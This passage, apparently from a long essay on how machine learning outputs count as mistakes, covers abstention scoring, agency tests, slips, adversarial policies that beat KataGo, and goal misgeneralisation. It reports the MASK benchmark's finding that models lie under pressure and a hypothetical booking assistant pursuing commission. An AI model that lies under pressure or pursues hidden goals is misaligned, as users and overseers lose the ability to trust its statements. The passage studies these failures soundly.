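The September 2025 text of the paper mistakenly gives the penalty for this target as 2, which is the correct penalty for a target of two thirds. With a penalty of 2, a model that was 70% confident would gain 0.1 points on average by answering, even though its instructions were to withhold the answer.

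The old correction for guessing is also a confidence target. On a four-option exam, it deducts 1/3 of a point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a target of 0.25. Random guessing therefore gains nothing on average, but a student with even weak evidence for one option still expects to gain by answering.

### Benchmarks that count abstentions

Some newer benchmarks penalize errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and scores an abstention as 0, which is equivalent to a confidence target of 0.5. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that search documents before answering and deducts 4 points for each error, so the target is 0.8.

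*Why RAGs Hallucinate* doesn't tell the products about the penalty for wrong answers, because it is meant to measure how readily they abstain as sold. Kalai and colleagues want the confidence target stated, since one model can then be best at every target by adjusting its behavior. When the target isn't stated, larger penalties favor cautious models over bold ones. Hiding the penalty shows how the products will behave for ordinary users, but not whether they would have been more careful if asked.

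*KGHaluBench* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B had about the same amount of knowledge but abstained at very different rates. On the paper's first check, both gave an acceptable description of the subject 38.8% of the time.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Hallucinated | 30.0% | 58.7% |
| Abstained | 31.2% | 2.5% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 38.8 | 38.8 |
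| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | 8.8 | −19.9 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 | −51.2 | −137.2 |

Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two models, but Llama scores higher with any penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty of 3, though, a program that always answered "I don't know" would score higher than both.

Abstentions therefore need scoring too. *Know2Guess* (2026) separates questions that a model should answer from those on which it should abstain. Qwen3-8B abstained on every question where it should have, but also on 36% of those it should have answered. Llama-3-8B abstained on only 11% of the questions where it should have. Qwen3.5-9B had the highest overall score, abstaining on 92% of the questions where it should have and on 6% of those it should have answered.

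### Exploring, bluffing and playing a hunch

A guess in Horowitz's sense aims only at truth. Actions usually have other aims, so an action that looks like a guess may not be one.

Suppose a robot has to lift 100 parcels. Its usual grip works 60% of the time. A new grip is equally likely to be a good one that works 90% of the time or a poor one that works 10% of the time, so its chance on the first parcel is 50%. Anyone asked which grip is more likely to hold that parcel should say the usual one. But if the robot tries the new grip once, keeps it after a success and goes back to the usual grip after a failure, it will lift about 71 parcels on average instead of 60. In reinforcement learning, this is called exploration. Trying the new grip would be a mistake if the robot had only one parcel to lift, but with 100 it isn't an error, because what the robot learns is worth more than the parcel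 it may drop.

Many agents explore by picking some of their actions at random. These actions are guesses, but the engineer has the agent guess for a purpose, and nobody expects any particular action to be right.

Randomness can also be useful in itself when an opponent can exploit a predictable rule. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent. A player who picks rock 40% of the time and the others 30% each loses, on average, a net 10 rounds in every 100 to an opponent who always plays paper. For a classifier, whose inputs don't react to it, randomising never lowers the expected error. On the photograph that annotators split 60 to 40, it raised the error rate from 40% to 48%.

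In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who also plays at random, every move has an action gap of zero, so a losing move isn't an error even though another move would have won. The policy can be wrong if it makes some moves too likely, but we can learn almost nothing about that from one round.

Acting on a hunch looks more like guessing, because the agent relies on weak evidence about the facts. Goodman and Holguín (2022), in *Thinking and being sure*, distinguish what people are sure of from what they merely think, and argue that the two bear on action quite differently. The horse race shows why a hunch is a poor guide by itself. Someone may think that Ajax will win when he has a 40% chance. If a bookmaker pays winnings of 1 for every 1 staked on Ajax, a bet on him loses 0.2 on average. If the bookmaker pays 6 on Cody, a bet on him gains 0.26 on average even though he has only an 18%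 chance, so a gambler who backs Cody isn't guessing that he will win.

### When abstaining has consequences

On an exam, "I don't know" earns 0 because the rules fix it there. A robot that stops, a car that waits or an assistant that asks its user a question has also done something, and what follows may be better or worse than 0. If $a$ is the average value of abstaining and a wrong action loses $\lambda$ points, acting is better when

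$$q - (1-q)\lambda > a \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{\lambda + a}{1 + \lambda}$$

With a penalty of 3, the required confidence is 75% only if abstaining has no consequences.

| Instead of acting, the agent | Value of abstaining | Act only if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Stops, at no cost | 0 | 75% |
| Waits, and the delay costs 0.4 | −0.4 | 65% |
| Asks, at a cost of 0.1, and always gets the right answer | 0.9 | 97.5% |
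| Defers to a person who is right 90% of the time | 0.6 | 90% |
| Defers to a person who is right 50% of the time | −1 | 50% |

When deferring has no drawbacks, an agent should act only if it is more likely to be right than the person it would defer to. Uber's test car delayed braking and relied on its operator, who was looking at her phone. Holding back would have been a sensible policy if she had been paying attention, but because she wasn't, it was a much worse action than braking immediately.

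Waiting can also improve the evidence. The forager can turn the photographed mushroom over and see its underside. If doing so adds a loss of 0.1 and identifies the species, the average loss falls to 0.1, compared with 0.9 for discarding the mushroom without checking. A classifier restricted to "edible", "poisonous" and "I don't know" has no output for turning the mushroom over. A policy that includes this action can be wrong by taking it too often or too rarely.

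## Choosing, misjudging and slipping

People say that a classifier chose the wrong label as readily as they say that a robot chose the wrong grip. An argument for using the same verb goes like this:

1. To choose is to select one option from several.
2. A policy selects one action from several, so it chooses.
3. A classifier selects one label from several, by the same arithmetic.
4. So a classifier chooses too.

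It is nearly true that a classifier selects a label, but the selection rule is separate from the network, and a classifier that only reports probabilities selects nothing. The same is true of a policy network and its actions, so selection doesn't distinguish classifiers from policy networks.

The argument's weak point is its claim that selecting is enough for choosing. A coin-sorting machine selects one of several slots for every coin, and nobody thinks that it chooses. If selecting isn't enough, the arithmetic that classifiers and policies share supports equally well the conclusion that neither chooses. Choosing requires something more, which some policies may have and classifiers may lack.

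### Picking between equals

A shopper facing a shelf of identical soup cans has to take one but has no reason to prefer any of them. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser (1977), in *Picking and Choosing*, call this picking, and they reserve "choosing" for cases where the person's preferences determine which option to take. To compare actions with labels, it helps to define choosing a little more narrowly, as selecting an option because of its expected consequences.

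Picking can't be wrong given what the picker knows, because the options tie. If the can someone picks turns out to be spoiled, taking it was wrong only given the facts, which the picker didn't know. When a classifier gives two species exactly the same score, it also picks, usually by taking the one listed first.

A choice can fail in a way that a coin sorter's selection can't, because the chooser may have expected the wrong result.

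### Would it act differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for whether a system selects an output because of that output's effects. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water, but it isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

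Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it heads for with probability $p = 0.75$ and slides the other way the rest of the time. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

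and if it heads left, the chance is 0.3. Now suppose the ice gets worse and $p$ falls to 0.25. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the ice from repeated trials will head left in order to slide right. At $p = 0.5$ both directions give an even chance, and the mouse can only pick.

Kenton and colleagues conclude from this test that a thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. They say the same of most policies trained by reinforcement learning. Once training ends and the weights are frozen, the policy will not adapt to a changed environment, though training in that environment would have produced a different policy.

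The same test applies to the systems in the earlier sections. Suppose a machine packs the mushrooms that a classifier labels "edible" and throws away the rest, and someone swaps the two chutes. The classifier's labels stay the same, and would do so even if the developer retrained it on the same labelled photographs, because that training doesn't depend on where the mushrooms go.

If a mechanic reverses a car's steering, a policy trained on recordings of a careful driver will keep turning the wheel as before, and retraining it on the old recordings won't change that. The driver would adapt, and the policy could then learn the change from new recordings. So any sensitivity the policy has to the consequences of its actions comes from the driver it copies.

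If the rules of Go changed so that the smaller territory won, retraining AlphaGo's first network on the same 30 million expert positions would give the same network as before, but retraining its second network through self-play would give a very different one.

A planner predicts what each action will lead to and then chooses one, so it adapts to a change without retraining as soon as its predictions reflect that change. A language model's weights are also fixed, but its input can describe the change or include the results of its own earlier actions. Whether it then acts differently has to be checked case by case.

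| If someone changes what the outputs lead to | Does the finished system adapt? | Would the same training adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom classifier | No | Only if someone changes the labels or the loss |
| Car policy trained on recordings | No | Only if the driver makes new recordings |
| Go network trained by self-play | No | Yes |
| Planner | Yes, once its predictions reflect the change | Not needed |
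| Language model | Sometimes, if the input reveals the change | Only if training used rewards that reflect it |

Training complicates the classifier's row, because swapping the labels in the training data would produce a network with swapped outputs. So if the loss counts as part of the world, the classifier and its training process together pass the test, though they adapt only to the score. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the analyst includes.

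The test is also easy to pass. A two-line program that discards a mushroom whenever the risk exceeds the forager's threshold will adapt if someone enters new values for how bad each outcome is. On this definition the program chooses, though it doesn't deliberate and presumably has no experience. Anyone who wants "choose" to mean more will have to say what else to look for. The minimal definition is still useful because it makes "the policy chose badly" a claim we can test by experiment, and for a frozen image classifier the claim is usually false.

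### The shopper and the detective

Choosing is only part of acting. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man going round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If all goes well, the two lists end up identical. Suppose the shopping list says butter but the man buys margarine. The mistake is then in his performance, and he can't correct it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list. If the man buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the record, and the detective can correct it by changing the word.

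A classifier's label is like an entry in the detective's list of what the shopper bought. When the label doesn't match the mushroom, the label has to change. An action is more like the purchase itself, provided there is a shopping list it is supposed to match. If it doesn't match, the mistake is in the action.

Imitation learning mixes errors of classification with errors of action. When a network outputs a move that differs from the expert's, the scorer marks an error, whether the output is treated as a prediction of the expert's move or as a move in the game. The distinction matters when the expert blundered, because a network that outputs a better move has predicted the expert incorrectly but played well.

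Later philosophers turned Anscombe's example into a general doctrine about "direction of fit": beliefs are supposed to fit the world, and the world is supposed to fit desires and intentions. On this view, a wrong label and a wrong action would be the same kind of mismatch, differing only in which side should change to fit the other. Frost (2014), in *On the Very Idea of Direction of Fit*, argues that no single relation of fit can play both roles. A variation on Anscombe's example makes this plausible. A record is false whenever it differs from what the man bought, whatever caused the difference. But if a tub of margarine falls into his basket unnoticed, his shopping no longer matches the list, yet it would be odd to say that he performed badly at that moment. An error of performance requires the man to have been doing something, as well as a mismatch.

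### Slips

We also can't tell from a mismatch with the list why the man went wrong. He may have taken the margarine for butter, or he may have known which was which and reached out of habit for the tub he usually buys. In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), the psychologist Donald Norman calls the second kind of error a slip, meaning that the person does something other than what they intended. He uses "mistake" only for cases where the intention itself was at fault. In one common type of slip, a familiar routine takes over from a less familiar one, as when someone sets out for the shop and drives to the office. In *Slips*, Amaya (2013) treats errors like these as mistakes of performance, since they needn't come from any fault in what the person believes or wants.

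A network has several possible counterparts to these. The closest to a misjudgement is a wrong estimate of how good an action is. Suppose a robot always takes the action with the highest estimate. If it overestimates a poor grip enough to rank it first, it will use that grip every time the same estimates come up.

An unlucky sample looks more like a slip. Take a policy that gives the best action a probability of 95% and the worst one 5%. In one run out of twenty it will take the worst action, even though it ranks the actions correctly. Whoever deploys it can prevent this by always taking the most probable action, which would do nothing for a wrong estimate. But it is a slip only if the most probable action counts as the one the system was meant to take. Measured against the probabilities themselves, nothing went wrong, because an action with a probability of 5% is supposed to come up now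 and then. (Engineers sometimes randomise on purpose, as in rock-paper-scissors.)

The closest match to a slip is a correct plan badly carried out. The plan must exist separately from the actions so that someone can compare the two.

When there is no separate plan, an observer has to infer the cause of errors from behavior. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model for this. The model assumes that an actor may have blind spots, which are features of the situation that it can't perceive. It also assumes that the actor takes random actions a share $\eta$ of the time and otherwise takes the best action for the situation as it perceives it. The observer knows the best policy and sees the true situation, the action and whether the action was an error.

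In one test, an agent on a 10 × 10 grid had to collect green objects and avoid red ones but couldn't tell the colors apart, and 10% of its actions were random. From 100 recorded actions, the method gave a probability of 70% to the correct answer, that the agent could see where the object was but not its color. But it overestimated how many actions were random, rating 40%, the highest value it could return, as most likely. The results were worse when 30% of the actions were random and the method assumed almost none were, because it then attributed the random actions to blind spots that the agent didn't have.

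The kind of error affects how to fix it. In a second test, Ramakrishnan and colleagues had people cook dishes from memory in a kitchen where salt and sugar looked the same. Labels on the jars would prevent people from confusing the two, and a reminder of the recipe would prevent errors of memory.

### Certain of winning

Misjudgement is much easier to see in a game-playing program that outputs a value estimate, because the estimate can be read directly. KataGo is a Go program far stronger than any human. Its network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of KataGo's chance of winning. The network learned to make this estimate by predicting the results of games KataGo played against itself, which is a classification problem with two labels. KataGo uses both outputs to search through possible continuations and select a move.

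Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Their first successful attack worked only when KataGo played with little or no search. The opponent got KataGo to pass early, which ended the game in a position that KataGo lost under the scoring rules it had been trained on. A simple ban on early passing stopped this, and the opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games.

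Wang and colleagues then trained a new opponent against the protected program, and it found a deeper fault. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The new opponent lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Although amateurs can beat this opponent, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo, at a search setting that makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players.

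For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring. A 99% forecast that turns out wrong has a log loss of about 4.6, compared with 0.01 for one that comes true. These losing actions therefore began with an error like the detective's, because the network misclassified a losing position as a winning one. The search relied on that misclassification and so chose a bad action.

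This doesn't look like a slip, because the moves that lost the game were good ones by KataGo's own estimates. More search helped only a little. With 10 million search steps per move, which takes over an hour on expensive home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of their games, without computer help. The fault is therefore general enough for a person to understand and exploit, rather than tied to one freak sequence of moves.

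KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

| Defence | Result against the original attack | Result against newly trained attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions added to training | Defended well | Lost 56% of games, even with 65,536 search steps per move |
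| Nine rounds of training against ever newer attackers | Defended well | Lost 81% of games with 512 steps |
| A different network design (a vision transformer) | Still vulnerable to ring attacks | Still vulnerable to ring attacks |

The attack that won 81% of games used less than 5% of the computing power that went into the defended program. Most of the new attacks were again rings, but of a different size or with a different shape inside. People handle these variations easily once they have seen the idea, but the defended networks seem to have learned only particular rings. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because playing only against itself may never test how a program judges groups.

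They also found that one opponent gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, after which a rule against repeating positions stops KataGo from taking a stone back. The network's inputs mark the moves that this rule forbids, so the network had the information but failed to use it.

### Carrying out someone else's plan

An experimenter can study execution separately from planning by giving the model the plan. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model didn't have to devise a plan or recall anything outside its context.

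All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Yet the best of the first group tested, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half its runs within 15 turns. Some decline is to be expected. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, the number of steps after which the chance of a perfect run falls to $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With a step accuracy of 99%, the chance of a run without errors falls to one half after 69 steps, and with 99.9%, after 693. For it to fall that far in 15 steps, the average step accuracy has to be as low as 95.5%, well below Qwen3-32B's accuracy at the start.

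Accuracy on individual steps fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each step by whether the model added the right amount to its own previous total, so an early error didn't make every later step count as wrong. They then varied the number of wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, and models got the hundredth step wrong more often when the record contained more errors. Very large models handled a long, error-free record almost perfectly, but errors in the record still made them less accurate.

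These errors resemble the slip a person makes when losing count. The models did much better when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them, so they had the necessary abilities. Unlucky sampling is a poor explanation, because changing how randomly the models sampled their outputs didn't change the pattern.

But earlier errors may lead to more errors because a language model first learns to continue text plausibly, and another wrong sum is a plausible continuation of a page full of wrong sums. The output is a failure of execution when judged by the experimenters' instructions, but it may not be an error at all as a prediction of text. As with the shopper, we have to decide which task the model was doing before we can call the output a slip.

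Prompting ordinary models to write out their reasoning first didn't remove the effect. But Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering didn't show it, even when every earlier total in the record was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers, and deleting the history also helped models without this training. When Sinha and colleagues asked for many additions in a single turn, GPT-5 could add lists of up to 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply an accuracy of about 99.99% per step. These are all 2025 models, and adding numbers allows only one correct plan, unlike most work people give to agents.

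### Errors that people report aloud

People can say what they are trying to do while they do it, which gives an observer a record of their intentions, separate from their actions, that can be used to identify slips. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) used such statements to sort errors by type in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*. They recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players must work out the rules and the goal for themselves. They compared 144 completed human games with 119 completed by language models, each running inside software that helped it store observations and make plans.

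An error counted as a false belief if the player had accepted a rule that the game's code contradicts. One player was sure that a shape had to enter another before its length could change, then found that clicking on its end was enough. A planning failure was an attempt that didn't reach a stated goal. An execution error was an input that differed from the intended one, such as a click just outside a button.

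| | Humans: errors | Humans: later corrected | Models: errors | Models: later corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs about rules | 15 | 11 (73%) | 593 | 451 (76%) |
| Planning failures | 1,002 | 916 (91%) | 822 | 728 (89%) |
| Execution errors | 136 | 134 (99%) | 7 | 6 (86%) |

Humans made nearly one execution error per game, while the models made one in every 17 games. This is probably because a model writes down the position of its click and has no hand that could miss. An observer can therefore find a model's slip only where the action in its written reasoning differs from the one in its output.

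The models' 593 false beliefs aren't evidence that they misunderstand more than people do. As Liu and colleagues point out, models state their conclusions explicitly, which makes them easy to check, while people leave much of their understanding unspoken. The people also said 79 times that they didn't understand a rule at all, compared with 29 times for the models.

Both groups corrected false beliefs less often than failed plans, although with only 15 human cases the difference could be chance. A real difference would make sense, because a failed plan shows up on the screen, while a false belief can go unnoticed as long as the player's actions happen to work. All of these games ended in success despite the uncorrected errors.

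The categories are less separate than they appear in the table. One player planned to put an orange object in place before moving a yellow one, but moving the yellow one also moved the orange one. Liu and colleagues count this as a planning failure, but the plan failed because the player didn't know a rule. They used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for much of the annotation. They report accuracy checks for other labels, such as 97 correct out of 100 for the moment when a player first understood a rule, but not for these error labels.

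The recordings show that language models with fixed weights found out what their actions did in unfamiliar games, and changed what they were doing when they turned out to be wrong. With the right software around them, the models pass Kenton and colleagues' test for agents, at least in these games.

### False statements that are not mistakes

Language models can also produce a false statement without misjudging anything or slipping. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates a model's accuracy from its honesty by comparing the truth, what the model answers when asked neutrally, and what it states under pressure. The paper calls the neutral answer the model's belief if it stays consistent when the question is repeated. A belief is inaccurate if it is false. A statement is a lie if it differs from the belief and the speaker intends someone to accept it.

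One of their propositions is about the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. Suppose a model has to write publicity material, and a rate of 4% would be convenient.

| Neutral answer | Statement under pressure | Accurate belief? | Honest statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | Yes | Yes |
| 11.4% | 4% | Yes | No |
| 4% | 4% | No | Yes |
| 4% | 11.4% | No | No |

A scorer who only checks statements against the truth would mark the two statements of 4% as the same error. One comes from a false belief, which better information would correct. The other was made under pressure, and the model gives the right figure as soon as the pressure is gone. The scorer would also give full marks for the last row, where the model makes a true statement that it believes is false.

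Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 such cases. The ten models they list, all from early 2025 or before, lied in between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of cases. Evasive answers didn't count as lies, and no model was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. The automatic scoring agreed with human scoring in 86% of a sample of 150, so small differences between models mean little.

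Calling the statement a "lie" also implies an intention to mislead, which the benchmark doesn't test for. Ren and colleagues built that intention into the scenarios by choosing situations in which a false statement would plausibly mislead someone. But a model might write "4%" because it is following instructions, whatever readers will come to believe. The test of Kenton and colleagues suggests checking this by keeping the instructions the same, changing what the statement would lead to, and seeing whether the statement changes.

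Knowing more does not make a model honest. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but to be less honest (correlation −0.60).

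## Failure, or success at something else

To call an output wrong, we have to know what the system was supposed to do, and people sometimes disagree about that. Suppose a detector in a roadside camera fires for horses, but also for cows at night. One engineer calls it a faulty horse detector, while another calls it a sound detector of "horse or cow at night".

### Why correlation can't settle it

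Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the second description. In the 1980s Jerry Fodor raised it against theories on which a brain state represents whatever it reliably correlates with in the world. Fred Dretske had proposed the best-known theory of this kind in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981).

Suppose the detector has fired 1,000 times, 950 times for a horse and 50 times for a cow at night. "Horse" fits 95% of the firings, and "horse or cow at night" fits all of them. If the best fit determines what the detector detects, the second engineer is right. But he would be right about any detector, because he can always add the apparent errors to the description. If the detector starts firing for brown tarpaulins, he can say that it detects horses, cows at night and brown tarpaulins. Under a theory that uses correlation alone, a detector can never be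 wrong.

Dretske's answer was that a state represents only what it correlates with during a learning period, while a teacher is correcting the learner. Anything else that triggers the state later does so in error. The proposal suits trained networks unusually well because their weights stop changing on a known date. Fodor objected that a cow at night would also have triggered the state during the learning period if one had appeared, so the state already correlated with the wider category.

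Fodor proposed that cows at night set the detector off only because horses do, and not the other way round. An engineer could check this by retraining the detector. If she removed the horse photographs, it would fire for neither animal. If she instead added night-time cows with the correct label, it would stop firing for cows but still fire for horses. But if the original training photographs had included many night-time cows labelled "horse", the detector could learn to fire for either animal without photographs of the other, and Fodor's rule would support the second engineer's view.

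### What training selected

Ruth Millikan used function to distinguish failure from success at something else. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts today because pumping kept their ancestors alive, so pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a by-product. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, so we can say it has failed.

Teleological theories explain what a mental state is about by the biological functions of the state or of the mechanisms that produce and use it (PhilPapers, *Teleological accounts of mental content*). Supporters regard these functions as descriptive facts (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*). The theories can therefore count a state as wrong without assuming anything about what ought to happen.

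In a network, the selection process is training. If the updates strengthened the detector because firing for horses lowered the loss, then its function is to fire for horses, and it malfunctions when it fires for a cow at night. To learn what an activation represents, a researcher would have to study how the network was trained as well as what triggers the activation.

The main objection, according to PhilPapers, is that functions are too indeterminate to fix what a state is about. If no training photograph showed a cow at night, the rules "fire for horses" and "fire for horses and for cows at night" had the same loss, so training can't have selected one over the other. Millikan replies that we should look at whatever uses the signal and ask what must be true for that use to succeed. This helps if the signal goes to a program that succeeds only when a horse is present, but not if the signal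 was only ever compared with a label.

Kingsbury argues in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan* that the details of the theory also answer two other common objections, one about mental states that have never occurred before and one about beliefs that do their job despite being false. Networks have something close to such beliefs. For example, the document classifier reproduced most of the wrong labels in its answer key. If it learned to do so because its training labels had the same faults, then training selected those false outputs, and they are successes by the standard of function.

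The loss measures only a neural network's final output, so a part deep inside the network may have no clear function by itself. For example, one part might fire for horses, cows at night and submarines, and another for horses and tarantula legs. The network could still recognise horses perfectly by combining the two.

### What the detector leads the system to expect

On a rival answer, whether the system was wrong depends on what it predicts, not on its history. Suppose someone is about to shine a torch on the animal. If the camera's software confidently predicts a mane and the torch shows horns, the software was wrong. If it gave even odds to a mane and to horns, "horse or cow at night" accurately described what its signal meant.

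This account gives an engineer something to test, even when the system's history is unknown. But a bare classifier produces a word and predicts nothing further. A prediction also needs interpreting, because "mane" might itself mean "mane, or horns in poor light". A network that predicts the next frame of a video avoids this regress, since anyone can compare its numbers with the real pixels. A language model avoids it too, but it would count as right even when it correctly predicts a false sentence. For example, "The earth is flat" can be an excellent prediction of how a flat-earther's web page continues.

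Philosophers haven't agreed on an answer. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a philosophy blog post, reports a conversation with three philosophers who said that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. Its author thought that Dretske, Millikan and Fodor had made important progress.

### Patterns that people can't see

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply the puzzle to a network that blinks at photographs of stop signs. Training shows only that it responds to some property of the pixels that most positive examples have and most negative ones lack. The property may be too complicated for anyone to grasp. A few pieces of coloured tape can stop the network from blinking at a sign that any driver would recognise. They point out that this is a misclassification only if the network was detecting stop signs. If it was detecting the obscure property, and the tape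 removed that property, the network was right not to blink.

They themselves think that nothing inside a network determines what its output means. They imagine a bank's program that gives an applicant called Lucie a score of 550. The number is a credit score because of facts outside the network, such as its training on millions of cases that human assessors had scored. With other training data, the same program could have estimated people's political affiliation.

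The obscure properties can help predict what a photograph shows. In 2019 a group that included Andrew Ilyas made small changes to photographs so that a network put them in a different category, and then relabelled each photograph with that category. Nearly every new label looked wrong to a person, such as "cat" on a picture of a dog. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures did much better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It could not have learned about cats from anything visible in the altered dog pictures, so the faint patterns must also occur in real photographs of cats.

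An adversarial change that exploits such a pattern makes the network misclassify the animal, even though the rule it applies does predict labels. Communications of the ACM quotes Ilyas as calling this "a fundamental misalignment between humans and machine-learning models".

But a pattern can predict the label without being a feature of the animal. Lens flare predicts that the sun was near the edge of the frame, but it comes from the lens. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, Buckner (2020) accepts that networks may be detecting predictive features that people can't understand, and argues that we need a theory of artefacts like the flare to understand them. If the pattern for "cat" comes from how people photograph cats or how the network processes images, relying on it is a weakness that new conditions may expose. But if the pattern comes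 from the cats themselves, the network may have found something that people had missed.

### Five standards for one camera

In *What Does It Mean When Machine Learning Makes a Mistake?*, Kirmer draws a bolder conclusion from a hypothetical language model that writes a fluent paragraph about the moon being made of green cheese. Users would call this a mistake, but she says it isn't one, because the output met the model's training goal of sounding like human writing. She contrasts this with a model that estimates house prices, where builders and users share a clear goal and can measure how close the estimates are.

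Kirmer is probably right about why builders and users misunderstand each other, but her claim is weaker as a definition of a mistake. Companies usually train language models further, to be accurate as well as fluent, and a paragraph that misleads someone doesn't meet that goal. Even when a model is trained only on text, the loss measures the probabilities the model gives to what people wrote. It doesn't score the paragraphs the model generates, so by that standard the moon paragraph is neither a mistake nor a success.

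The training objective is only one possible standard for judging the road camera, and it can differ from the others. Suppose the maker meant the camera to report loose horses. The annotators only had to say whether each picture showed a horse, and they mistook cows at night for horses. The farmer who bought the camera wants to know about any loose animal on the road.

| Picture | Output | Training loss | By the label | By the facts | By the maker's intention | By the farmer's interest |
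|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose cow at night | "Horse", 60% | 0.51 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Horse with a rider | "Horse", 99% | 0.01 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Loose cow by day | "No horse", 99% | 0.01 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |

All three outputs match their labels, and the one with the highest loss is the only one that helps the farmer.

When a model's output is a word that people read, the facts are the best standard for judging whether it is wrong. The maker chose "horse" because buyers would take it in its ordinary sense, so the alert for the cow is false whatever training selected for. Function matters more for activations inside the network, which nobody reads as words. Whether the farmer should keep the camera depends instead on his own interests.

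### Running past the coin

An agent's failed run can be just as ambiguous. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a platform game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still got past the obstacles to the right-hand end and ignored the coin.

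An agent that runs past the coin earns nothing, and neither does one that falls into the first pit, so the return doesn't distinguish them. But the agent that runs past the coin has kept its skills and is using them for something its trainers didn't intend. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means competently pursuing, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

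The horse detector has the same problem. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned identical rewards in every training level, so training couldn't favor one over the other. Moving the coin in some of those levels would have made the rewards differ. An agent seeking the coin would also run right if it wrongly expected to find the coin at the end, so a false belief could explain part of the behavior. That explanation is poor if the agent passes a coin in plain view.

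Paul Christiano made a related distinction in a 2018 essay, *Clarifying "AI alignment"*. He calls an AI system aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. Such a system can still misunderstand the operator or get the facts wrong, as a well-meaning human assistant can. He distinguishes these mistakes from cases where the system isn't trying to do what the operator wants.

Suppose someone asks an assistant program for the cheapest flight and it books an expensive one. Showing it the right price will change the booking if it misread a price, but may change nothing if its training rewarded it for earning commission. Correcting the information is therefore a practical way to tell a mistake from a different goal, if someone can rerun the task.

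### Bias, variance and the "hot mess"

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure dominates by running the same model on the same task many times. They reasoned that a system with a wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while a "hot mess" should fail in a different way each time. Bias is the distance between the average output and the right one, and variance is the spread of the outputs around their average:

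$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

For multiple-choice questions, their main results use a version based on cross-entropy. A version based on squared error gave similar results and is easier to work through. It treats an answer as a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, and compares that list with the one for the right answer.

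| Model's answers to one question with four options | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Any of the four options, at random | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Right in 90% of runs, otherwise always the same wrong option | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |
| Right in 90% of runs, otherwise any wrong option | 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.187 | 93% |

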